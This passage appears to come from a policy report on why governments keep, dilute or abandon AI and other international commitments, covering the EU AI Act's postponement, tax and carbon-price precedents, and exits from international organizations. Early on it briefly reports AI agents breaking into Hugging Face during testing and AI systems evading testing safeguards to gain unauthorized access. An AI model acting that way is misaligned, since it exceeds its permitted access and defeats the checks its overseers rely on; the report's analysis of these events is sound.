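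The American position may have influenced all three countries. A government that endorsed a UN institution on 21 September risked a dispute with Trump the next day. The November text proposed no such institution, and a member of his cabinet took part in the discussion. But no official from the three countries appears to have given this as a reason, and Canada and Germany, which also depend on the US, signed in September.

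If Britain and Japan attended without signing, only France changed its answer between the two months, which leaves much less to explain. Britain and Japan would have supported technical cooperation and declined the joint text both times.

### What would have happened without the incident

Much of this diplomacy had begun before July. At the G7 summit in Évian in June, Macron urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set globally accepted testing standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The leaders promised closer coordination on frontier AI risks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

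The governments at the summit had a different shock in mind. Days earlier, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, and the company had taken the models offline. The other governments wanted access to American systems, and they discussed a scheme to grant it to "trusted partners". According to ABC Color, the Paris meeting followed on from those talks, so Macron might well have held a similar meeting even without the Hugging Face break-in.

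Other events were also scheduled before the incident. World leaders go to New York every September, and Britain was already due to chair the G20. Officials and journalists already expected Trump and Xi to discuss AI before the Call appeared, and Chatham House had recommended diplomatic back-channels in March.

The incident had a clearer effect on the arguments for the September statement, which said that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) links this passage to Hugging Face, and DCNews reports that the initiators cited the attack to show why their proposals were urgent. But Støre said he had launched the initiative in response to concerns raised by people from AI companies. The timing supports him. The G20 endorsed light rules about seven weeks after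 the July break-in, and the Call came only 19 days after that endorsement. The September warnings are the more likely trigger, although the summer's incidents presumably helped make them believable.

The Paris Call's main remedy, a duty to test models before release, also does not match the incident. It would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of unreleased models. Governments had wanted such tests since at least the Seoul summit, and the incident gave supporters of testing a new occasion to ask for them, much as Birkland would expect. The developers' promise in the Call to be able to shut down models during training and internal use fits the incident better. It is probably the best candidate for a commitment that governments and companies would not have written in the same way without the summer's events.

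The incident did not clearly unite or divide the governments that had taken part in the earlier summits. It strengthened the case of those that already wanted rules, and their demands made an existing disagreement with the United States more visible. No government withdrew from an earlier commitment. Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye supported both sides. They belong to the G20, whose ministers had unanimously advised against new regulatory bodies, and they signed the Call less than three weeks later. The two texts may be compatible if the advice concerns only national regulators. The G20's leaders are due to adopt the Carolina Principles formally in December. If any of the four refuses, it would be the first sign that the incident had led a government to abandon an agreement it had already made with the United States.

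## Costly rules as shocks

A group of governments can come under pressure even without an accident, when a rule they agreed on takes effect. Companies then have to hire staff, document their products and perhaps hold some of them back. The ministers who announced the rule as an achievement, or their successors, have to defend the burden it imposes.

### Why the cost comes late

A government gains public support when it signs up to a rule, but the rule does not reduce support until it takes effect. Suppose signing raises the government's support by 4 points, and applying the rule three years later lowers support for whoever is then in office by 6. A government that thinks it has an even chance of still being in office expects to lose only 3 points, so it signs. If it then loses office, its successor loses the 6 points without having gained the 4.

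The cost also becomes more concentrated. When countries sign a commitment, nobody knows exactly which products the rule will cover or how much testing and paperwork it will require, so few companies have a clear reason to fight it. As the start date approaches, particular companies find out what they will have to pay. The benefits remain spread across many people, most of whom will never learn that the rule protected them.

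An AI incident can raise both the value and the cost of staying in a commitment. The start of a costly rule provides no new evidence of danger, so it is closer to the version of the five-member example in which only the costs rise and the unequal group breaks up.

Birkland's focusing events also take industry by surprise, but a rule's starting date is public years in advance, so companies have time to organize. Their pressure can therefore peak long before that date, often after news that compliance will be harder than expected.

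### The AI Act and the Omnibus

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The *high-risk* duties apply to AI used for particular purposes, such as selecting job applicants, assessing credit and policing, and to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Anyone who sells such a system must manage its risks, document it, make human oversight possible and have it assessed against the Act's requirements. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

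The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started. In the law's preamble, the legislators attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

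| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
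| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The rules for general-purpose models stayed enforceable. The Commission's enforcement powers and the related penalties were due to start in August 2026, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the Act's general starting date. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

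The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. Besides the new ban, it gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, sole authority over most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The National Law Review therefore warned companies against treating the law as a broad pause on AI regulation.

### Who wanted a delay

In a note for a meeting of EU ministers on 6 June 2025, Poland formally proposed delaying the parts of the Act for which technical standards were not yet available (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*). Its deputy digital minister told MLex that any delay should depend on finishing the tools companies needed to comply. Later that month, Sweden's Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying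 Measure* (Privacy Daily, 2025). The idea was also gaining support in Germany and the Czech Republic (Stieffatre, *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*). Denmark backed it while chairing the Council, where member governments vote on EU laws (Agence Europe, *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

Poland, Sweden, Denmark and the Czech Republic had the same prime ministers in June 2025 as in May 2024, when the Council adopted the Act. Only Germany, of these countries, had changed its government. Leaders can evidently turn against the timing of a rule they accepted themselves once its cost becomes clearer.

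European companies asked for more than the governments did. In July 2025, 46 executives, including the heads of Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, requested a two-year pause covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) also lists ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral. Of these seven companies, only Mistral is known for developing general-purpose models. The others mostly sell products or services in which they may want to use AI.

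Some of the pressure came from the United States. Vice President Vance attacked "excessive" European regulation in February 2025, and in June the US Chamber of Commerce strongly supported the Polish proposal (Helzer and Torres 2025). The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions US demands alongside a report in which Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, urged the EU to reduce regulation to become more competitive. Chatham House attributes the EU's move away from safety to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth.

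The Commission at first resisted a general postponement. In June 2025, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU should not rule out delaying parts of the Act if standards were late, but in July the Commission declined to offer a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission not opening door to generalised "grace period"*. In September, 31 civil society organizations demanded in EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) that governments carry out the Act on time. The Commission proposed the Omnibus two months later.

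Parliament approved the final text of the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) list three governments voting against a farming law that day, but no votes against the Omnibus and no abstentions on it. Belgium and Greece regretted the extra four months for marking AI-generated content. Belgium added that its agreement depended on the new ban on sexual images, so the ban helped secure support for the delay.

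The pattern of delays suggests that pressure from European industry mattered more than pressure from the US. Most developers of frontier models are American, so a concession to the US would probably have started with the rules for general-purpose models. The EU instead postponed duties that many European manufacturers, banks and employers would have had to meet. It kept the rules for general-purpose models, which put little domestic burden on most member states, though France was a partial exception because of Mistral.

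There may also be a practical explanation for why the rules for general-purpose models were not postponed along with the high-risk duties. They had already applied for almost a year, and most major developers had agreed to follow a voluntary code on how to comply with them. The AI Office enforces these rules itself, so they did not have to wait for national authorities. Neither official reason for postponing the high-risk duties therefore applied strongly to them. The US government may also object more strongly once the Commission tries to fine an American developer.

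### Governments that missed their own deadline

Every member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems and acts against those that break the rules, while a notifying authority approves the organizations that assess systems before sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Germany was among the states that missed it, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

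The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, found that only nine states had named both authorities by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had published plans or named one authority, and six had named none. Three of the nine, Finland, Italy and Slovenia, passed the necessary laws only after the deadline, so at least 21 of the 27 states missed it.

Being late does not fully explain which governments wanted a pause. Poland, Sweden, Germany and the Czech Republic had still not completed the task in June 2026, but Denmark supported a pause even though its law took effect on the day of the deadline. Austria and Estonia had named no authority, yet neither was prominent in the campaign for delay.

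Late appointments did give everyone an argument for postponing the Act. The legislators cited missing authorities as a reason for the Omnibus, although governments were responsible for appointing them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause leads governments to put off naming authorities. Each delay then makes a pause easier to justify. This can happen without any government planning it, because governments have little reason to appoint a regulator early if the duties it will enforce may be postponed.

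### Dilution

The Omnibus is a clear case of dilution. All 27 states are still bound by the AI Act, but the legislators changed it through the normal procedure, so providers of high-risk systems temporarily have fewer duties than the states had promised to impose. States that missed the deadline for naming authorities, by contrast, were in non-compliance, because the obligation still applied and nobody had agreed to change it.

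Supporters can argue that the delay preserved the commitment. Without it, companies would have had to meet duties in August 2026 before the standards were finished, and most countries would not have had all the authorities needed to supervise them. Some governments might have enforced the Act while others ignored it. According to IAPP's *Navigate 2025*, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, considered a delay acceptable because companies "need time" to learn what they must follow, though he also warned of its dangers.

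The new dates are also fixed. The Commission had proposed starting the duties when standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. The legislators made those the starting dates. Companies can now plan for them, but the duties can't start earlier even if the standards are ready.

However, the 16-month delay may permanently exempt some systems launched during it. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. A recruitment system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable, but may now be exempt for as long as it is sold.

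Other provisions weaken the Act's requirements without delaying them. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. The definition of a safety component is now narrower, so fewer systems may count as high-risk. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, although the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a weak source, attributes the machinery exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

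The Omnibus weakened the high-risk part of the Act but preserved the part that matters most for frontier AI. The realistic alternative to the delay was widespread non-compliance rather than withdrawal, since a state cannot leave one EU law while staying in the Union. The delay was probably better than non-compliance if governments use the time to prepare.

December 2027, when the postponed duties are due to start, will be the best test of why governments delayed them. If the authorities and standards are in place and the duties start, lack of preparation was probably the main obstacle. A second postponement with the authorities and standards in place would suggest that governments were unwilling to impose the cost. Some disagreement was already visible in 2025, when Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, expected governments that supported a delay to divide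 over how far to change the Act.

### An exemption from the global minimum tax

The EU postponed its AI rules for every provider. Governments can also weaken a commitment by exempting companies from one country, as they did with the global minimum tax.

In October 2021, more than 130 countries and territories, including the US, agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country where they operate. If a group pays only 9% in one country, that country can collect the missing 6 percentage points. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. A government therefore cannot shield its companies from the tax by staying out of the agreement.

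President Biden's administration supported the agreement, but Congress never passed the laws needed to carry it out. In Putnam's terms, this was involuntary defection. It became voluntary on 20 January 2025, when President Trump declared in a memorandum that the agreement had no force in the US. By then the EU and several other members had started to apply the tax, so American companies still faced it abroad.

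The US responded by threatening to raise taxes on investors from countries whose own taxes it considered unfair. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have raised them by 5 percentage points a year, up to a maximum of 20. On 28 June, the G7 announced an understanding that would exempt corporate groups with US parent companies from part of the system, and Congress dropped the proposed tax. On 5 January 2026, the 147 members of the wider tax forum, which the OECD coordinates, adopted detailed rules for the exemption, which apply to financial years from the start of 2026.

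American groups can still owe a top-up tax to the country where they earn a profit. But if that country does not charge one, other countries can no longer collect the difference from those groups. The US justified this exemption by pointing to its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which is about 12.6% to 14% from 2026. That tax is easier on companies because they can combine profits from different countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another.

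The exemption made it easier for the most reluctant member to keep the commitment, but it may have made it harder for others. European governments now have to explain to their own companies why American competitors face lighter rules. Those companies have a new reason to demand a similar concession.

The EU has comparable leverage over frontier AI, because American developers must follow the AI Act if they want to sell in Europe. If the US threatened retaliation over the rules for general-purpose models, the EU could formally keep the rules but accept American supervision in place of its own. This would dilute the rules much more than it did the minimum tax, because most frontier models come from American companies. The EU would still supervise Mistral and perhaps a few Chinese developers, but not the American companies it most needs to supervise.

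### A postponed carbon price

A carbon price on household fuels has a more visible cost than the AI Act. In 2023, the EU agreed to introduce one from 2027 on fuels used for road transport and heating buildings. Suppliers would have to buy a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide their fuel emits, and would pass most of the cost on to customers. A price of €45 a tonne, about the level that would trigger the release of extra permits, would add roughly 10 cents to a litre of petrol.

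The political risk differs widely between countries. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and Germany has had a national price on these fuels since 2021, so voters there already pay something similar. In Poland, many households heat their homes with coal and had no comparable charge. The EU planned to spend up to €65 billion from permit sales to help vulnerable households and small businesses, but voters would notice the higher price immediately, while the help would depend on national programmes.

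On 5 November 2025, environment ministers agreed to delay the start by one year, to 2028. The delay was part of a bargain on the EU's climate target for 2040, and Parliament's negotiators accepted it the following month. Poland, Hungary and Slovakia still voted against the ministers' bargain, but it passed by majority vote. The delay may have helped by keeping hesitant governments on board.

Fuel suppliers had begun monitoring their emissions in 2025, so the carbon price, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, did not depend on unfinished standards. The law already allowed a one-year delay if energy prices were exceptionally high, but ministers changed the date without waiting to see whether that condition would be met. The carbon price is therefore a clearer example than the AI Act of governments postponing a rule because it could hurt them politically.

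Both delays came before anyone had paid the full cost of the rules. Governments were responding to what they expected companies or voters to do, so neither case shows whether the original rules would have been as unpopular as governments feared. Once the carbon price starts, it may be harder to remove, because households and governments will depend on the money it raises. Similarly, companies that have already paid to comply with the AI Act might oppose loosening it, because they wouldn't want competitors to avoid the same expense.

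### When one country's rule burdens its partners

The governments that postponed the AI Act relieved their own companies of a burden. A government can also act alone in adopting a rule that puts much of the burden on its partners, as the US did on 12 June 2026.

That afternoon, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, including Americans. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Kahn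 (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the department had used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical evidence. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the risk as small, and the government did not publish evidence that could be compared with the company's account.

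The order had no exception for allies, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). This was especially awkward for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. A partner gains less from joint testing if it can lose access to the tested model without warning. In the example with five members, staying would be worth less to the partners, while their own costs would not change.

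No joint declaration on AI guarantees access to American models, so the order broke no commitment of that kind. But it made an existing worry more concrete. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a fear among American partners that Washington could use a "kill switch" on AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement, and links that fear to European efforts to depend less on American technology.

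The suspension lasted roughly 18 days, according to AI Central's newsletter *Tug-of-War*. It reports that one American startup, Lindy, moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek during that time, and that Chinese models' share of usage by American companies on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from about 11% before February to more than 30%. Much of that increase may have come before the June order, and Chinese models were also far cheaper, so the increase is weak evidence of the order's effect.

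Governments did not turn away from the US in the same way. In late June, ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain programme. Losing access to two models did not stop them from joining, although they had probably been negotiating for some time and the programme mainly concerns chips, minerals and energy. For a country without frontier developers, breaking with the US would put access to many more models at risk.

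EU governments could postpone the AI Act because they had votes in the Council. America's partners had no vote on the June order, so at the G7 summit a few days later they could only ask for "trusted partner" access that would exempt them from any similar order in the future.

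## Exit, non-compliance and contagion

A government without enough votes to change a costly rule can leave, stay without complying, or comply while complaining in public.

### Leaving, ignoring and objecting

In a *formal exit*, a government ends its obligation by following the procedure in the agreement, usually a written notice and then a waiting period. A leader whose supporters resent foreign constraints may gain more by leaving publicly than by quietly ignoring the agreement. Exit also suits a government that wants to do openly what the agreement forbids, such as laying mines along a border.

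A government can stay in an agreement, and remain bound by it, without complying. This makes sense when voters or an industry object to one obligation but other people at home value the rest of the agreement. It can also happen without the government choosing it, when a legislature refuses to pass a law or a ministry never gets round to the work.

A government can dissent from a commitment by criticizing it or threatening to leave while still complying. Dissent appeals to a leader who wants credit from one group of voters when leaving would hurt another group, such as exporters or the armed forces. In 2018, President Trump called NATO obsolete and threatened to leave. Other members sped up their defence spending, and the US stayed (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, the
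 same paper, reports that by some calculations governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. Harsh words about an AI commitment are therefore a poor sign that a government is about to leave it.

These links between domestic pressure and type of response are inferences from individual cases. Nobody seems to have tested them on a large sample.

### The EU's refugee relocation scheme

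In September 2015, after hundreds of thousands of people had reached Greece and Italy by sea, the EU decided to move 160,000 asylum seekers from those two countries to other member states within two years. Ministers adopted the larger part of the scheme, covering 120,000 people, by majority vote. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it.

The EU later withdrew 54,000 of the places, originally meant for people in Hungary, which left the governments to find room for about 98,000 people. They relocated about 34,700. Hungary and Poland took nobody, and the Czech Republic took 12.

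Poland had voted for the EU's scheme to relocate asylum seekers. A month later, the Law and Justice party won the Polish election after campaigning against the scheme, and the new government never took anyone in. In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán held a referendum on EU quotas in 2016. About 98% of valid votes went against them, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Neither government tried to leave the EU. Most of their voters supported membership, and both countries received large EU subsidies.

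The open refusals explain only a small part of the shortfall. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic together owed about 10,000 places, but the scheme fell more than 60,000 short. Germany took about 40% of its share and France about a quarter, although both had voted in favour. Part of their shortfall was not their fault, because registration in Greece and Italy was slow and only certain nationalities qualified.

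Hungary and Slovakia challenged the scheme in the EU's Court of Justice and lost in 2017. In April 2020, the Court ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law. It rejected their argument that their responsibility for public order and security allowed them to ignore the scheme altogether. But the scheme had expired in September 2017, so the ruling led to no relocations, and the Court imposed no fine.

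The EU has stronger enforcement powers than any international AI body, yet it took four and a half years to establish that three members had broken the rule. A ruling that late would have no effect on an untested frontier model released years earlier.

### How often countries leave

The political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have compiled the most complete list of exits from international organizations. Working mainly from news reports, they found 488 exits since 1914, in data covering 198 countries and 534 organizations. About four-fifths were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions, in which an organization forces a member out. A suspension can lead to a withdrawal. African regional organizations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after military coups, and the three governments then left the Economic Community of West African States, partly to save face.

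There were 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no increase in recent years. They think exits seem more common because the press reports threats and announcements that governments later take back. In *Brexit Domino?*, Walter (2021) writes that withdrawals have become more frequent, but she also counts exits from treaties, such as the American withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on military observation flights and the growing number of investment treaty terminations.

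Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only organizations that have a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The Paris Agreement on climate change is not on their list, and the AI summit declarations would not qualify either. The World AI Cooperation Organization might qualify once it exists.

Treaty exits are also rare. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and only 572 cases in which one state left while others stayed bound, or fewer than eight exits for every 1,000 ratifications. Downs and colleagues would point out that the low figure may partly reflect how little many treaties require.

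Many exits are temporary. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that about half of the countries that leave later return, though they reported 40% in their 2024 study. The US has gone back and forth more than most. It announced that it was leaving UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1983, came back in 2003, left again in 2018 under Trump and returned in 2023 under Biden. It is due to leave a third time at the end of 2026. The last three changes each followed a change of party in the White House, as one would expect if how hard it is to keep a commitment depends on who is in office.

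### Outliers, declining powers and nationalists

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas regard withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move. A government first tries to change an organization from inside, by voting, lobbying or withholding money. If this fails, it threatens to leave, and occasionally does. The governments most likely to go this far want different policies from the other members and are losing power. A declining country expects its bargaining position to get worse, so it has less reason to wait than a rising one.

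Trump's threat to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, succeeded. In 2018 he objected that the US paid too much for deliveries, particularly compared with China. The members agreed to lower American costs, and he withdrew the threat before the waiting period for leaving ended.

The US already holds a different position on AI from many of its partners. Its companies still lead, so it is not obviously a declining power. But if American officials came to expect China to close the gap, this theory suggests they would press for better terms while the lead lasted.

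In a 2019 article, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compared several explanations for why countries withdraw from intergovernmental organizations. Divergent preferences and contagion were the main predictors, followed by how democratic the country and the organization's other members were. Nationalism did not help predict withdrawal. Choi (2021), in *Nationalism and withdrawals from intergovernmental organizations*, repeated the analysis with a different measure but found that nationalism was a key cause.

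Both results can be right, because the two studies measured nationalism in different people. The 2019 article measured it in parties in government and opposition, while Choi measured it in the leader. Party nationalism is the better measure if a legislature has to approve an exit, and the leader's nationalism is better if the leader can decide alone. American presidents have often left international agreements without a vote in Congress, and no legislature has to approve a withdrawal from a political declaration. Choi's measure is therefore probably more useful for AI commitments.

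Researchers also disagree about whether countries are more likely to leave international organizations that have more authority over them. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) argue in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* that such authority has always affected members' decisions to withdraw. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link. If Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild are right, a body that could order a halt to a model's release would lose more members than one that compares test methods.

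### What a country loses by leaving

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) found in *Exit from International Organizations* that governments face consequences for leaving. Firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade them, other countries sign fewer treaties with them, and they are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

Schmidt studied the first exit from each of 222 treaties and compared how often the remaining members and countries outside the treaty made new agreements with the country that left. In the seven years after an exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with that country than they otherwise would have. Countries outside the treaty did not react in the same way, even though the exit was equally public. Schmidt concludes that states respond more to a broken promise made to them than to general information about who is reliable.

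The effect was greater when the exit attracted more attention. It also spread to other subjects after exits from security and economic treaties. His main example is France's 1966 withdrawal from the agreement on the status of NATO forces. The other members tried to punish France even though they knew the withdrawal was coming.

A loss of 7.9% is noticeable but small. A government that would have made 50 agreements with its former partners makes 46. Large countries may also escape some of the other penalties. The US, for instance, has a permanent seat on the Security Council, so other countries can't punish it by voting against it in Council elections. A government that abandons an AI declaration also breaks no treaty, so its partners may have less reason to feel cheated than the partners Schmidt studied.

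### Do organizations survive when members leave?

In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organization as dead if it had fewer than three members left, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its secretariat. By that definition 136 died, about 0.7% of organizations a year. They used survival analysis to estimate whether a member's exit changed an organization's risk of death in the following year.

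Exits in general had no clear effect. The remaining members often agree with each other more than they did with the one that left. Japan left the International Whaling Commission after trying for years to get its ban on commercial whaling lifted, and the remaining members were more united against whaling as a result.

This comforting result is uncertain, because the estimate is consistent with anything from a 60% fall in the risk of death to a sixfold rise. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that the risk rose with the share of members that left, but in the published version this effect is too uncertain to support that conclusion.

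After a founding member left, an organization's risk of dying was about five times as high, with a margin of error from 1.4 to almost 20 times. Here too, the exit may be a symptom of the organization's decline rather than a cause. Founding members left the Warsaw Pact before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War caused both the exits and the dissolution. Organizations also die so rarely that a fivefold increase in risk amounts to only two or three deaths after the 74 founder exits in the data.

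By contrast, organizations that lost an economically powerful member rarely died soon afterward. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 51 such organizations. Five eventually died, but the estimated risk of death in the year after an exit was practically zero. The researchers suggest that these exits can push an organization to reform or bring the remaining members together, and that many powerful states later rejoin. The US left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it later rejoined six.

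One of those was the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which helps poorer countries build up their industries. When the US left in 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured. The US did not return, but Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland offered extra money.

But the evidence that a powerful member's exit helps an organization is thin. At the ordinary death rate for organizations, the expected number of deaths in the year after the roughly 100 such exits in the data is below one, so finding none is unsurprising. Tests over longer periods gave mostly similar results, but powerful states may belong to sturdier organizations to begin with, and statistical controls may not fully capture this. It is safer to conclude that an organization can survive the loss of a powerful member than that it benefits.

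### If the United States left an AI commitment

The US was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes and is by far its most important member for frontier AI. The 2024 findings suggest that a US exit would be more dangerous to the network because the US is a founder, but less dangerous because it is economically powerful. They are not precise enough to show which effect would be larger.

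The network could probably continue without the United States. Britain coordinates it, the other institutes have their own staff, and they could still agree on how to test a model. Governments also agreed on the Paris Call without an American signature.

But an organization can survive without doing what its members created it to do. The whaling commission continued after Japan left, but Japan was then free to hunt whales commercially. Similarly, an agreement to test frontier models could survive an American exit but no longer cover most of them.

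The closest parallel among defunct organizations may be the International Bauxite Association, formed in 1974 by countries that mined bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Australia produced about 30% of the world's supply. After it announced its departure in 1991, the association lost money, direction and influence over the market, and eventually dissolved. The US share of the world's largest AI supercomputers is far greater than Australia's share of bauxite was.

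Even without the US government, American companies can still make promises of their own, as some did in Paris, and those that sell in Europe must follow EU law. The remaining governments might also agree on more among themselves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest this happened in global health, where governments agreed a treaty on pandemics after the US had announced it was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO). They doubt that such a broad and binding treaty would have been possible with the US in the negotiations, though they accept that it may cover fewer countries and that the WHO will have less money and expertise.

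The US might also return after an election, but its shortest absence from UNESCO lasted five years, longer than the period from the Bletchley summit to the Paris Call. After a similar absence, a government returning in 2031 would learn little about the systems of that year from tests of a 2026 model.

So far the US has shown no sign of leaving the network. In January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, many of them in fields such as development and the environment, where the administration disagreed with their aims. Only a handful of the 66 were among the roughly 90 formal organizations to which the US belonged. In July the American institute was still taking part in the network's work. Governments have little reason to leave a body when membership requires little of them.

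### Contagion or a common cause?

*Contagion* means that one member's exit or breach makes another's more likely. In the five-member example, this happens because each departure reduces the value of staying. An exit can also show other governments that leaving is politically safe, or give their voters the idea of leaving.

A series of exits does not prove contagion, because several governments may leave for the same reason and would have left even if nobody had gone first. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, exits peaked mostly in periods of political upheaval. Germany, Italy, Japan and some of their allies left the League of Nations and other bodies in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union and its allies left several UN agencies between 1949 and 1952. Whaling countries left the whaling commission in clusters after its rules changed, with no obvious leader.

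Looking at which countries stayed is one way to tell whether exits are contagious or have a common cause. If they have a common cause, countries exposed to it should leave even when no other country has, and unexposed countries should stay. If exits are contagious, some unexposed countries should follow the first to leave, and exposed countries should be slower to leave when no other country has done so.

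UNIDO's second crisis is harder to judge. Britain left in 2012, and Lithuania, New Zealand, France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia followed by 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe this as a virtual domino effect. They also say that Canada left several organizations in the early 2010s to save money, without needing another country's example. Most of the countries that left UNIDO were European and under pressure to cut spending after the financial crisis, and Greece and Portugal had needed international bailouts. Britain's exit may have drawn their attention to one way to save money when they were already looking for savings.

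In 2019, the same two authors found that contagion was one of the main predictors of withdrawal. In 2026, they wrote that one exit does not usually prompt others. Both can be true if exits are very rare to begin with. If each of an organization's 100 members has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving in any year, and a powerful member's exit triples that chance for the rest, the expected number of further exits rises from about 0.1 to about 0.3 a year, so most likely no other member would leave that year.

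### Did Brexit encourage others to leave?

After Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, politicians in other member states, including Marine Le Pen in France and far-right politicians in Slovakia, demanded referendums of their own, but ten years later no other member had left.

Walter explains this by arguing that voters learn from watching another country leave. Leaving is risky partly because nobody knows what will happen, but once one country tries it, voters elsewhere can see the result. A good result encourages them and a bad one deters them. She tested this with six waves of surveys during the exit negotiations, covering 58,959 people in the other 27 EU countries. She also used a survey of 2,241 voters in Switzerland, which is outside the EU but has many agreements with it.

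She found that Brexit both encouraged and deterred support for leaving. The effects were larger among people who followed Brexit closely and smaller among those who interpreted the news to fit their existing beliefs. *The reverberations of British Brexit politics abroad* (Malet and Walter, 2023) reports similarly mixed results from other research. Several studies found that Brexit reduced support for leaving among voters and parties in the remaining countries, while others found effects in both directions.

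The EU's response also mattered. If the remaining members give a departing country generous terms, they make leaving more attractive to each other. If they refuse, they may lose trade and cooperation themselves. The EU gave Britain much worse access to its market than members have, and people across the continent watched years of difficult negotiations in London on the evening news.

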